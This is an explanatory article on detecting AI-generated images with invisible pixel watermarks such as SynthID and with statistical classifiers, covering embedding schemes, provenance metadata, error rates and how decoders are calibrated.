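# Invisible pixel watermarks and statistical classifiers for detecting AI-generated images

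## Two ways to detect a generated picture

AI image generators turn written descriptions into pictures, and the best ones produce pictures that people often cannot tell from photographs. Journalists, social media platforms and ordinary viewers therefore need another way to find out where a picture came from. Two methods use the pixels themselves. An *invisible watermark* is a signal that a generator's maker hides in the pictures it produces, for a matching program to find later. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. A *statistical classifier* is a model that has learned from large numbers of real and generated images to score how likely a picture is to be generated, without relying on a hidden signal.

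"Watermark" here always means the invisible kind. A visible mark, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, is a weak form of identification. Google DeepMind's August 2023 launch post, *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, notes that anyone with basic editing tools can crop it off.

### Pixels and noise

A computer represents a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high therefore has about 3.1 million numbers. Raising or lowering every number by one leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but a program comparing the two versions would find a difference in every number. Both detection methods depend on patterns that a program can measure but people can't see.

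Many of today's generators are *diffusion models*. Developers build one by adding random noise to real pictures, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and training a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure random noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. The user's text prompt guides each estimate, so the image gradually comes to match the prompt, such as "a dog on a beach". Many models do all of this on a small, compressed version of the image, then use another network to expand the result to full-size pixels.

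A developer can add a watermark by altering the starting noise, the model's weights (the learned numbers that govern its behaviour) or the finished picture. A classifier has to rely on unintended traces of the generation process. A generated picture's pixel values come from a series of network operations rather than a lens and a sensor, so their fine statistics may differ from those of a photograph.

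### Two different questions

A watermarking system checks whether an image carries a mark that a known party put there. An *encoder* adds the watermark, and a *decoder* looks for it. *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which the decoder extracts a candidate signal from the image and measures how far it is from the signal the encoder uses. If the distance is small enough, the decoder counts the image as watermarked. How realistic the picture looks doesn't affect the result, because the decoder can work "without dependence on statistical differences" (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*).

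A classifier estimates whether an image statistically resembles generated ones. Guo and colleagues call such programs passive detectors because they use only artifacts already in the image. Their great advantage is that they need no one's cooperation. Anyone can run a classifier on any picture, including one from a freely downloadable model whose user would never have added a watermark. But statistical resemblance is less exact than a match with a known signal. The classifier's judgment depends on which real and generated images the developers trained it on, and a new generator may leave traces unlike any in those images.

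The two methods differ most clearly when the result is negative. If a decoder finds no watermark, the picture may be a photograph, it may come from a generator that adds no watermark or one that this decoder cannot read, or somebody may have destroyed the mark. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), when the company's public checking tool finds no signal in an image, it gives no definite verdict on whether OpenAI's products made it. A classifier's low score is at least some evidence that a picture is real, though how much depends on how well that classifier does on pictures of that kind.

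A positive result from a watermark decoder is evidence of what happened to the file, not proof that the whole scene is artificial. Google DeepMind takes a detected SynthID watermark as a sign that part of the image is likely generated, so a holiday photograph with an AI-made sky could test positive.

### Provenance and detection

In *SynthID-Image*, the paper that documents Google DeepMind's system, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call establishing provenance "materially different" from detecting AI-generated content. Provenance means what made a file, when, and what edits followed. They complain that public discussion tends to focus on detection instead.

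Some proponents of watermarks, who build one themselves, regard detectors that work without a watermark as generally less reliable. They also expect detection alone to become a poorer guide to origin as generators improve. Those are empirical claims, but their other argument needs no measurements. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would only label a picture "generated", without identifying which company's model made it or for which customer. A watermark can carry a *payload*, a short string of bits that records such things. An ordinary real-or-generated classifier would therefore be of little use to a company that wants to trace a harmful image back to one of its own services.

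Someone who sees a startling picture online usually wants to know whether any AI generator made it. A watermark-based provenance system can identify only pictures from generators that take part in it, and many do not.

### Metadata, and how it goes missing

Writing a picture's origin in its file is a more direct way to record it than hiding a signal in the pixels. Image files have room for *metadata*, information stored next to the pixels, such as the date or the camera model. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes Content Credentials, an open standard for metadata that makes tampering detectable.

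When a camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the C2PA standard saves a file, it records statements about the file's origin and edits, including any use of AI. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content that no longer matches if the content changes, and signs the package with a private key. Other software can then check that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that nobody has altered the picture or the statements since. According to C2PA, viewers cannot judge from provenance information alone whether content is accurate. For example, a genuine, properly signed photograph can still appear under a false caption.

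Content Credentials hold more detail than a watermark can, but they are easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not its metadata. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or changing the file format can also strip or break the record. This can happen by accident, and anyone who wants to delete the metadata can do so easily.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether machine-readable signs of AI origin survive posting on social media. In September 2026 they made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, where the platform accepted the format. Fifteen of the 17 files carried such signs before posting. The researchers then downloaded the posts where the platform allowed it and repeated the checks. The platforms had stripped most of the signals. The exceptions were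 signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still read, and both tools look for SynthID. The test was small and included video, but it used ordinary uploads to four of the largest platforms in Europe.

The practical argument for putting a mark in the pixels is that copying the picture also copies the mark, at least until an edit damages it. C2PA's standard allows for watermarks as a backup, called a "soft binding". If an image's credentials have been stripped, its watermark can be used to find a stored copy of them. OpenAI now puts both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark in its images for the same reason.

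### How to count the errors

Watermark decoders and classifiers both usually produce a score. A decoder's score measures how well an image matches the expected watermark, while a classifier's score measures how much the image resembles generated ones. Someone then has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the result counts as a detection.

Two rates describe the effect of that choice. The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of images the detector should flag that it does flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of images it should not flag that it flags anyway. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

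Take an invented classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1, and a test set of 1,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs. Its developers try two thresholds:

| Threshold | Generated images flagged | Photographs flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 999 | 100 | 99.9% | 10% | 94.95% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 94.95% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a classifier's accuracy on generated images and its accuracy on real ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of the generated images and 90% of the photographs, which averages to 94.95%. At 0.9, it correctly classifies 90% of the generated images and 99.9% of the photographs, so the average is the same, and a developer could truthfully advertise "95% accuracy" at either threshold. But suppose a picture agency runs the classifier on an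 archive of 100,000 genuine photographs. At 0.9, it wrongly flags about 100 of them, which a few people could check by hand. At 0.5, it wrongly flags about 10,000, and the agency would be better off not using it.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead even more. If a test set holds 9,500 generated images and 500 photographs, a program that answers "generated" every time scores 95%, even though its false positive rate is 100%. Balanced accuracy reveals this failure because the program scores only 50%, no better than guessing. But only the false positive rate itself shows the 10% error in the table.

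*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an early study of general-purpose classifiers, relied mainly on average precision, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank generated images above real ones. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to how one would behave in use. The paper's accuracy figures assume that real and generated images are equally common.

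Gowal and colleagues care about false positive rates far below 1% because they expect decoders to check most of what people share on the web. They compare watermarks by how many marked images each one misses when its false positive rate is 0.1%. Even that rate would produce a million false alarms per billion unmarked images. They also insist on one fixed threshold for all kinds of edited images, because a deployed detector can't pick a new threshold for each edit, and tests that do so give overly optimistic results.

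The true positive rates of the two methods are not directly comparable, because a classifier's rate covers all generated images and a decoder's covers only those that carry its watermark. A decoder can therefore have a true positive rate of 99% and still miss most of the generated pictures in circulation, if most of them lack its watermark. For either method, the probability that a flagged image is AI-generated depends on the *base rate*, the share of AI-generated images among all those that go through the detector.

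### From copyright marks to SynthID

Watermarking is the much older method, and was first used to protect copyright and trace leaked copies. Andrew Tirkel and Charles Osborne coined the term "digital watermark" in December 1992, and Tirkel and colleagues demonstrated a working one the following year. Classical schemes used mathematical transforms to represent a picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then hid a signal where it would be hard to notice. In the late 2010s, researchers began training neural networks to hide and read the signal instead.

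Classifiers for generated images grew out of image forensics, where researchers had long looked for traces of manual editing, such as inconsistent compression. By the late 2010s several groups had trained classifiers on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading type of image generator. These classifiers tended to work well on images from the generator they were trained on and badly on images from others. In December 2019 Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a single GAN and tested it on ten other generators. With the right preparation of the training images, it worked on most of them. This made a general detector look feasible, but none of the eleven generators was a diffusion model, so the study did not show whether the classifier would work on images from those.

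In August 2023, Google released a beta version of its SynthID watermark to a limited number of Google Cloud customers who used Imagen, a text-to-image model. The tool for checking images reported one of three confidence levels instead of a yes or no. By October 2025, Google had put the watermark in more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI previewed a classifier for detecting generated images in 2024, and began adding SynthID to its own images in May 2026.

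## How a mark is hidden in the pixels

### A faint secret pattern

The simplest invisible watermark is a fixed pattern of tiny brightness changes. Take a black-and-white picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high, so that each of its 262,144 pixels has one brightness value. The watermark's owner uses a secret key to generate a pattern $w$ of the same size, made of equal numbers of +1s and −1s in random order. The encoder adds this pattern to the picture $x$ at a low strength $a$, so that pixel $i$ becomes

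$$y_i = x_i + a\,w_i$$

With $a = 1$, every pixel becomes one grey level lighter or darker, which is too little for anyone to notice.

To check a picture, the decoder generates $w$ again from the key, multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of the pattern and averages the products. For a marked picture with $N$ pixels, this average, the *correlation*, is

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i w_i = a + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i w_i$$

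The watermark contributes exactly $a$, because each $w_i$ multiplied by itself is 1. The last term is interference from the picture, and most of it cancels out because its plus and minus signs are random.

If the picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 40 levels, the interference has a standard deviation of 40/√N = 40/512, or about 0.078. An unmarked picture will have a correlation close to 0 and a marked one a correlation close to 1. That difference is about 12.8 standard deviations, which chance practically never produces. The decoder can detect the watermark, even though it is 40 times weaker at any single pixel than the picture's own variation, because it averages over a quarter of a million pixels.

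Suppose someone crops the picture to a 128-by-128 piece. If the decoder is given the piece's exact position, it can use the matching part of the pattern. But it has fewer pixels to average, so the interference rises to 40/128, or about 0.31, and the mark stands out by only 3.2 standard deviations. About one in 1,500 unmarked pictures would score that high. If the assumed position is off by even one pixel, the decoder multiplies each pixel by an unrelated entry of the pattern, and almost none of the mark remains in the average.

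Trying every position doesn't solve the problem, because the piece could have come from 385 × 385 = 148,225 places, and about 100 of the wrong ones would reach 3.2 standard deviations by chance. Rotating or resizing a picture also ruins the alignment and makes the search even larger.

### Moving the signal to coarser patterns

Compression also damages the simple scheme. The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones, because people hardly notice when those change. A random pattern that flips between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel consists largely of fine patterns, so the rounding removes much of it.

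Designers therefore turned to the frequency domain, where an encoder changes the amounts of such patterns instead of individual pixels. In *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996) argued that a robust watermark must be placed in the perceptually significant components of a picture, because ordinary processing can't remove those without visibly spoiling the image. The preferred method in a later patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (Cox, Kilian and Shamoon, 2001), inserts the mark into the picture's Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of waves.

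Fourier transforms help with alignment too. Shifting a picture sideways moves the waves but leaves their strengths unchanged, at least if the pixels that fall off one edge reappear at the other. A detector can therefore read a mark stored in the strengths without aligning the picture exactly. But people notice changes to the significant components more easily, so the encoder has to keep those changes small.

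Frequency schemes are still used, and Gowal and colleagues note that Stability AI revived interest in them by adopting one for its image generators. A popular variety, DWT-DCT, combines two frequency transforms. According to *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026), it often leaves visible artifacts and has no provable guarantee of robustness. Designers of frequency schemes also have to work out by hand where to put the signal, and a new kind of edit may require a new design.

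### Training an encoder and a decoder together

Neural networks can find a hiding place by trial and error instead. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, set out the approach that most later systems follow. They trained an encoder network and a decoder network as a pair, repeating one round of steps many times:

1. The encoder takes a picture and a random string of bits, and produces a slightly altered picture.
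2. The training program damages the altered picture, for example by blurring, cropping or compressing it.
3. The decoder takes the damaged picture and produces a guess for each bit.
4. The program computes a *loss*, a number that rises with the decoder's errors and with the visible change to the picture. It then adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to reduce the loss.

Without being given a design for the watermark, the networks learn a pattern that the encoder can produce, the decoder can read and the simulated damage doesn't destroy. To limit visible change, Zhu and colleagues penalised the difference between the original and altered pixels. They also trained a third network, the adversary, to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and penalised the encoder when the adversary succeeded. Without the adversary, the marked pictures had visible artifacts.

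The encoder gets a copy of the whole message at every pixel position, so it can embed any bit anywhere in the image. The decoder averages its measurements over all positions before it outputs the bits. This lets it handle images of any size and, like the correlation detector, combine weak evidence from the whole image.

To adjust the weights, the training program has to calculate how a tiny change to each one would affect the loss. JPEG compression prevents this calculation because it rounds numbers, and a tiny change usually leaves the rounded number the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on imitations of JPEG. One imitation kept only the 25 coarsest of the 64 brightness patterns in each block, and the nine coarsest patterns for each colour channel.

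Networks trained this way could also handle real JPEG compression. With 30-bit messages in images of 128 by 128 pixels, a pair of networks trained without any damage got 50% of the bits right after real compression, no better than guessing. A pair trained on imitation JPEG got 85%. The simulated edits therefore make a learned watermark robust, but they don't protect it against other edits unless those happen to resemble the ones used in training.

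More robust watermarks tend to change the image more visibly. The distortion that Zhu and colleagues measured implies that the pair of networks trained without damage altered brightness by about 1.5 grey levels per pixel, and a pair trained on every kind of damage by about 5.4. The trained networks did better than Digimarc, a hand-designed commercial watermark, on heavily cropped images, but worse under compression and blurring. The comparison was rough because the researchers had to apply Digimarc by hand and averaged its results over only ten images.

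In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) extended the same approach to marks that a phone can read from a printed photograph. Their encoder hides 100 bits in a picture of 400 by 400 pixels. It outputs a faint *residual*, an image of the changes alone, which the program adds to the original. Between encoder and decoder, they simulated printing and photographing by moving the picture's corners by up to 40 pixels, to imitate a tilted camera, and adding motion blur, poor focus, colour shifts, noise and compression. The decoder got an average of 98.7% of the bits right over 1,890 photographs of printed and displayed images.

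The researchers found that such networks are hard to train if all the requirements apply from the start. They set the penalty for visible changes to zero until the decoder was accurate, then raised it. They also began without simulated damage and added it gradually, increasing the simulated camera tilt most slowly. The encoder tended to add distracting patterns near the edges, perhaps because these helped the decoder locate the picture, so the researchers increased the penalty there.

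The 2026 paper *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* describes an encoder, a layer of simulated damage and a decoder as the generic design. Despite its popularity, this design is not clearly better than older schemes. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared two recent trained watermarks with Broken-Arrows, a classical scheme that uses a secret key. They tested all three on 200 photographs at the same strength, equivalent to about two grey levels per pixel. Broken-Arrows withstood ordinary processing about as well as the trained watermarks and was generally harder to attack deliberately. They left out cropping and rotation, reasoning that designers can protect any of the schemes against those separately.

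### The objective behind SynthID

SynthID belongs to the trained family. Gowal and colleagues write its basic training problem as

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is an image and $\tau$ (tau) is an everyday edit, both drawn at random.
- $f$ is the encoder, so $f(x)$ is the marked image.
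- $g$ is the decoder, which should answer +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one.
- $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the images and edits.
- $d(x,f(x))$ is how different the marked image looks from the original, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest difference allowed.
- $\min$ over $f$ and $g$ means that training looks for the encoder and decoder with the lowest average penalty.

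The first term in the brackets penalises the decoder for missing the watermark in an edited marked image, and the second penalises it for finding one in an edited unmarked image. Without the condition on $d$, the encoder could easily solve the problem by stamping a large black cross on every image.

Developers want the decoder to make as few errors as possible, but the error count changes in jumps, so the training program can't use it to work out which small adjustments would help. They instead minimise a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which also penalises correct answers when the decoder is unsure. They set the decoder's threshold after training.

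The formula also measures only average performance, so an edit that destroys the mark every time adds little to the loss if it seldom comes up in training. Someone who wants to remove the watermark will look for such an edit, and training against the worst case remains largely unsolved.

In the formula, marked and unmarked images come from the same population. This makes the task harder, because the decoder can't use the look of AI-generated pictures as a clue. Gowal and colleagues accept that this is not the best choice for any particular generator, but they wanted a watermark that would also work for generators that do not exist yet.

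For a payload, the encoder takes a second input, a string $c$ of $C$ bits, and the decoder has to recover it:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x,c))),c)\big]\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Every string of bits is equally likely during training, so the system does not depend on what the payload means. Google treats detecting a watermark and reading its payload as separate problems, so its decoder can report that a watermark is present without reading the payload.

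### Robustness, quality and payload

A watermark designer wants a mark that survives editing, is invisible and holds many bits, but each of these goals makes the others harder to achieve. For example, suppose the correlation scheme had to carry 136 bits, the capacity of SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners and describes in its paper. The encoder could divide the 512-by-512 picture into 136 parts and add the pattern in each part for a 1 or subtract it for a 0. Each bit would then have only about 1,930 pixels instead of 262,144, and its signal would fall from 12.8 standard deviations to 1.1. The decoder would misread about one bit in seven, even in an unedited picture. To restore each bit's signal to 12.8, the encoder would have to raise the pattern's strength to almost 12 grey levels, which would be visible as grain in a clear sky.

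A trained encoder can do better, partly because it adapts the mark to the picture. It can make stronger changes in foliage or fabric than in sky, and shape the signal so that the picture interferes with it less. But there is still a trade-off between robustness and invisibility. In Google's comparison, StegaStamp was among the most robust watermarks against several kinds of edit and also the most visible.

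Gowal and colleagues balance invisibility against robustness through their choice of losses, simulated edits, payload encoding and training images. Images with little structure are the hardest to mark, and requiring the mark to be invisible in them makes it less robust in all the others. Leaving some images unmarked can therefore improve the trade-off significantly. Nearly uniform images are obvious candidates, and a program can recognise them from basic statistics.

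### A pattern that depends on the picture

If every image carries the same pattern, anyone with enough marked images can recover it. Suppose an attacker averages 6,400 unrelated pictures marked with the simple scheme. Their contents average out to a nearly even grey, with a leftover variation of about 40/√6,400, or half a grey level. The pattern stays at a full grey level because it is the same in every picture, so it becomes easy to see. The attacker could then subtract it from marked pictures or add it to genuine photographs.

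SynthID's encoder creates a different pattern for each picture. Gowal and colleagues train it with losses that make a watermark taken from one image less likely to work on another. They want the mark to be "a specific signature of the content itself".

Ideally, the same model, prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked image, because two differently marked copies of one picture would reveal where the patterns differ. Images that are merely similar should carry different watermarks.

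### Testing whether people can see it

In the training objective, $d$ stands for how different two pictures look to a person, which nobody can compute exactly. Google's developers used formulas as rough guides but relied on people to judge whether the watermark was invisible.

For most candidate versions, members of the SynthID team looked at an original and its marked copy side by side, in random order, and tried to pick the marked one. The target was for them to be right about as often as if they were guessing, which is 50% of the time, give or take ten percentage points. The test was demanding because the team could zoom in, knew what earlier watermarks had looked like and deliberately included pictures that were hard to mark. As the marks became fainter, Gowal and colleagues added an option to abstain.

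Ordinary users never have the original to compare with, so each outside rater saw a single picture, marked or unmarked, and looked for artifacts. Google used 1,000 images from its Imagen generator, each 1,536 pixels square, in 25 categories that included black-and-white photographs, sketches and nearly uniform pictures. For each watermarking method, it collected 5,000 ratings of marked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones. It also mixed in ten images with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who recognised fewer than 70% of them.

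Generated images can have flaws without a watermark, such as malformed hands, so the useful figure is the difference in artifact rates between marked and unmarked images. If raters report artifacts in 25% of marked images and 20% of unmarked ones, the watermark has visibly damaged at least 5% of the images. SynthID-O had the smallest difference of the eight versions tested. VideoSeal 1.0, a watermark from Meta, had the second smallest, and StegaStamp had the largest.

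Google counts a watermark as invisible if the rates at which raters find artifacts in marked and unmarked pictures do not differ by a statistically significant amount. If raters find artifacts in a fifth of unmarked pictures, chance alone can move the difference by about 1.6 percentage points either way, even with 5,000 ratings in each group. A watermark that added artifacts to one picture in a hundred could therefore pass the test. Google was also comparing its own product with its competitors', though it used their published models and default settings.

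Automatic scores gave a different ranking. The best known is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change per pixel and is higher when the change is smaller. It doesn't depend on where the changes are. The one-level pattern from the beginning of this section is invisible and has a PSNR of about 48 decibels. Brightening only one square of 16 by 16 pixels by 16 levels instead gives a better score, about 54 decibels, even though the square would be easy to see in a clear sky.

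In Google's comparison, too, an early version of VideoSeal and a version of TrustMark, Adobe's watermark, had strong automatic scores, but human raters found many artifacts. Gowal and colleagues explain that the formulas miss obvious flaws, especially small ones. They are less consistent about how the scores perform overall, writing in one place that they tend to correlate with human judgment and in another that there is "little correlation". More sophisticated scores, which use neural networks to compare pictures, have a further problem because their developers usually trained them on natural photographs, which look nothing like logos, pixel art or sparse drawings.

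### Marks built into the generating process

SynthID is a *post-hoc* watermark, meaning its encoder adds the mark to a finished picture. An *in-generation* watermark is added while the model makes the picture, through the model's weights or its starting noise.

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark built into the weights of the image generator. The method is meant for models that anyone can download, for which a post-hoc watermark, added after the image is generated, offers little protection. In Stable Diffusion's public code, for example, a user could switch the watermark off by disabling a single line.

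"The Stable Signature" first trains an encoder and decoder in the style of HiDDeN and keeps only the decoder. It then retrains the part of the image generator that expands a small, compressed image into full-size pixels. One loss trains it to produce pictures in which the decoder finds a particular 48-bit signature, and another keeps the pictures close to those of the original model. The retraining took one minute on a single graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. Afterwards, every picture from the model carries the signature, and there is no separate watermarking step to disable. A company can give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature, but changing a signature requires retraining that part of the model.

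In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) changed the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, without changing the model. They took the noise's Fourier transform, wrote a pattern of concentric rings near its centre, and converted the result back into noise. The model then generated a picture in the usual way. The rings influence the layout of the scene instead of being laid over the finished picture, and a viewer can't tell their effect from the ordinary variety of a generator's output.

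To find the mark, the decoder runs the diffusion model backwards. Some versions of the generating procedure add no randomness after the starting noise, so the decoder can approximately retrace their steps from the picture, even without the prompt. It then checks the recovered noise for rings. A ring looks the same when turned, so the pattern survives rotation of the image. But only someone with access to the model can run this check. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) also reports that the decoder has trouble telling different ring patterns apart, so the scheme can carry only a small payload.

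Rings are not quite random, so they slightly change the model's starting noise and could affect its pictures. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this. Diffusion models draw each value of their starting noise from a bell curve centred on zero. The method encrypts the message into bits that look like fair coin tosses, then draws a value from the negative half of the curve for each 0 and from the positive half for each 1. Since both halves are equally likely, the values together follow the ordinary bell curve.

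Stable Diffusion starts a 512-by-512 picture from 16,384 noise values, enough for 64 copies of a 256-bit message. The decoder runs the model backwards, records which noise values are positive, decrypts the result and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit. Because of this repetition, it can misread many values and still recover the message.

The scheme comes with a proof that the watermark does not reduce image quality. If a program could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones in a reasonable time, it could also be used to tell the encrypted bits from truly random ones, because everything after the encryption is an ordinary computation. That would break the cipher, which cryptographers consider secure. So if the cipher is secure, no practical test can find a difference between marked and unmarked pictures, including a difference in quality.

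The proof depends on a fresh key for every image. If a company reuses both the key and the message, the encrypted bits are the same, and every picture starts from noise with the same arrangement of positive and negative values. Each picture may look fine, but together they will vary less than they should. To avoid this, a company with millions of images would have to store millions of keys and find the right one when it checks a picture. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), by the same research group, calls this the method's main practical obstacle and proposes a version that works with a fixed key.

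### Why Google marks finished pictures

In-generation watermarks therefore have an advantage in image quality. Gowal and colleagues concede that a post-hoc mark always changes the picture, while an in-generation mark need not. They still chose a post-hoc mark, mainly for deployment reasons.

Google has many image generators and keeps replacing them. An in-generation watermark is tied to a particular model, so each new model might need its own watermark, and a checking service would have to run more and more decoders. A post-hoc watermark can be the same for every model, with the payload recording which one made the picture. The watermarking team can repair, update or switch off the watermark without changing any generator. Other companies can use it too, as OpenAI now does.

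The amount of computation a watermark needs also matters. Google expects decoders to check far more images than encoders mark. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading add almost no work when the model makes a picture, but to check one, the decoder has to run a large diffusion model backwards. A post-hoc system adds a step after generation, which Google tries to keep to less than a tenth of the generating time, but its decoder can be a fast, specialised network.

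Gowal and colleagues also find post-hoc watermarks easier to test, because they can compare each marked picture with its original. With an in-generation watermark, there may be no original, and any loss of variety the watermark causes across millions of pictures is very hard to measure.

Cao and colleagues favour in-generation watermarks. They argue that a mark added afterwards is vulnerable to geometric changes such as cropping and rotation because it has no connection with how the model made the picture. This criticism is fair for the simple correlation scheme but not for every post-hoc watermark, since SynthID-O withstands such edits well in Google's tests. Cao and colleagues also list SynthID as an in-generation system, which contradicts Google's description.

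When a generator runs on the company's own servers, the company can add a post-hoc mark to each image, and the user receives only the marked version. Gesny and Giboulot give this as a reason why companies with closed models can use this simpler approach. The usual objection to post-hoc marks, that a user can skip the watermarking step, applies mainly to downloadable models.

### What Google has not published

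*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* calls SynthID a "private" scheme, and outsiders know its principles much better than its details. The main text of Google's paper doesn't give the architecture of the encoder or decoder, the images they were trained on, or the loss formulas that tie each pattern to its picture. Gesny and Giboulot write that SynthID divides images into patches to withstand cropping and rotation, but Google's main text doesn't mention this.

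The published measurements, including the 10,000 ratings and the 136-bit payload, are for SynthID-O. Google has not released the same figures for the version it uses on images from its own products, so these results are only indirect evidence of how visible or robust that version is.

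## How the mark is read

### From pixels to scores

Many trained decoders work at one fixed image size, so reading a watermark starts with resizing the image. SynthID-O carries its payload in a 512 by 512 pixel image, and TrustMark in a 256 by 256 pixel image. Gowal and colleagues found that a higher resolution allows a fainter mark at the same robustness, but they chose their image size based on the computation required.

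A picture 1,536 pixels square loses eight-ninths of its pixels in this step. A pattern that changed from one full-size pixel to the next would largely average out. In Google's comparison, the researchers therefore scaled each watermark from its system's working size to the size of the picture. Shrinking the picture then returns the pattern to roughly the size the decoder was trained to read.

The decoder then produces a detection score and one score for each payload bit, for a total of 137 scores with SynthID-O's 136-bit payload. Each score can be positive or negative. The sign of a payload score determines whether the bit is read as 0 or 1, and a score further from zero means the decoder is more confident in that reading. The decoder produces payload scores even for an unmarked image, so the bits are meaningful only if the detection score shows that a watermark is present.

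Some watermarking systems have no separate detection score, or a poor one. Their users have to decide from the bits alone.

### Counting matching bits

Suppose a company puts the same 32-bit payload in all its pictures. (Meta's WAM watermark holds 32 bits.) To check a picture, the decoder reads 32 bits and counts how many match the company's payload. Nearly all should match if the picture is marked, even if editing has flipped a few bits, and about half should match if it is unmarked.

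The usual test treats each match in an unmarked picture as a fair coin flip, independent of the others. All $2^{32}$ possible readings, about 4.29 billion, are then equally likely, and the probability of at least $m$ matches is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ matches})=\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{k=m}^{32}\binom{32}{k}$$

The term $\binom{32}{k}$ is the number of readings with exactly $k$ matches. For 27 matches it is 201,376, and adding the readings with 28 or more brings the total to 242,825. The probability of at least 27 matches is therefore about 0.000057, or 57 unmarked pictures in a million. For at least 26 matches it is about 0.00027, and for at least 25 about 0.00105. A company that wants a false positive rate of no more than 0.1% would set the threshold at 26, so the decoder could misread up to six bits of a marked picture and still detect it.

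This test is popular with researchers because they can calculate a false positive rate, even one as low as one in a billion, without any unmarked test images. But as Gowal and colleagues point out, the bits from a real decoder usually don't behave like fair coins, and rates calculated this way have proved misleading.

A trained decoder responds to features of a picture even when the picture is unmarked. Blue skies might push one bit towards 1 in most outdoor photographs. Two bits might also depend on much the same feature, so that they tend to be right or wrong together. Even modest departures from fair, independent bits matter, because the test depends on very rare events. The table compares fair coins with two invented decoders. One matches the company's payload 60% of the time at each bit instead of 50%. The other has fair bits, but they come in 16 pairs, and the two bits in each pair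 always match or fail together.

| Matches required | Fair, independent bits | Each bit matches 60% of the time | Bits match in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 32 | 0.027% | 0.91% | 1.06% |
| 27 of 32 | 0.0057% | 0.28% | 0.21% |

At a threshold of 27, the first decoder would raise about 50 times as many false alarms as the coin-flip calculation predicts, and the second about 37 times as many. That calculation would be exact if the company drew a new random payload for every check, because each bit would then have an even chance of matching whatever the decoder read. But the company uses the same payload each time, so any bias in the decoder affects picture after picture.

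### Ranking a picture against known ones

Google's developers prefer to measure how unmarked pictures score. They set aside a *calibration set* of $n$ unmarked images that played no part in training and record the decoder's detection score for each. When a new picture $x$ arrives, they calculate how unusual its score would be for an unmarked image:

$$p_0(x)=\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f_0(x_i)\ge f_0(x)\big]}{n+1}$$

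Here $f_0$ is the detection score, $x_i$ is the $i$-th calibration image, and $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the unmarked calibration images that score at least as high as the new picture. Statisticians call the formula's result a *conformal p-value*. If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

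If the new picture is also unmarked and of the same kind as the calibration images, it is equally likely to land at any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1 in $n+1$. A service that reports a watermark only when $p_0$ is at most 0.1% will therefore have a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. This holds regardless of how individual bits behave or how the scores are distributed.

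This method requires a large collection of images. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new picture outscores the whole calibration set and the sum is zero. With 99 images, the p-value cannot fall below 1%. Certifying a false positive rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 images, and one in a million takes at least 999,999.

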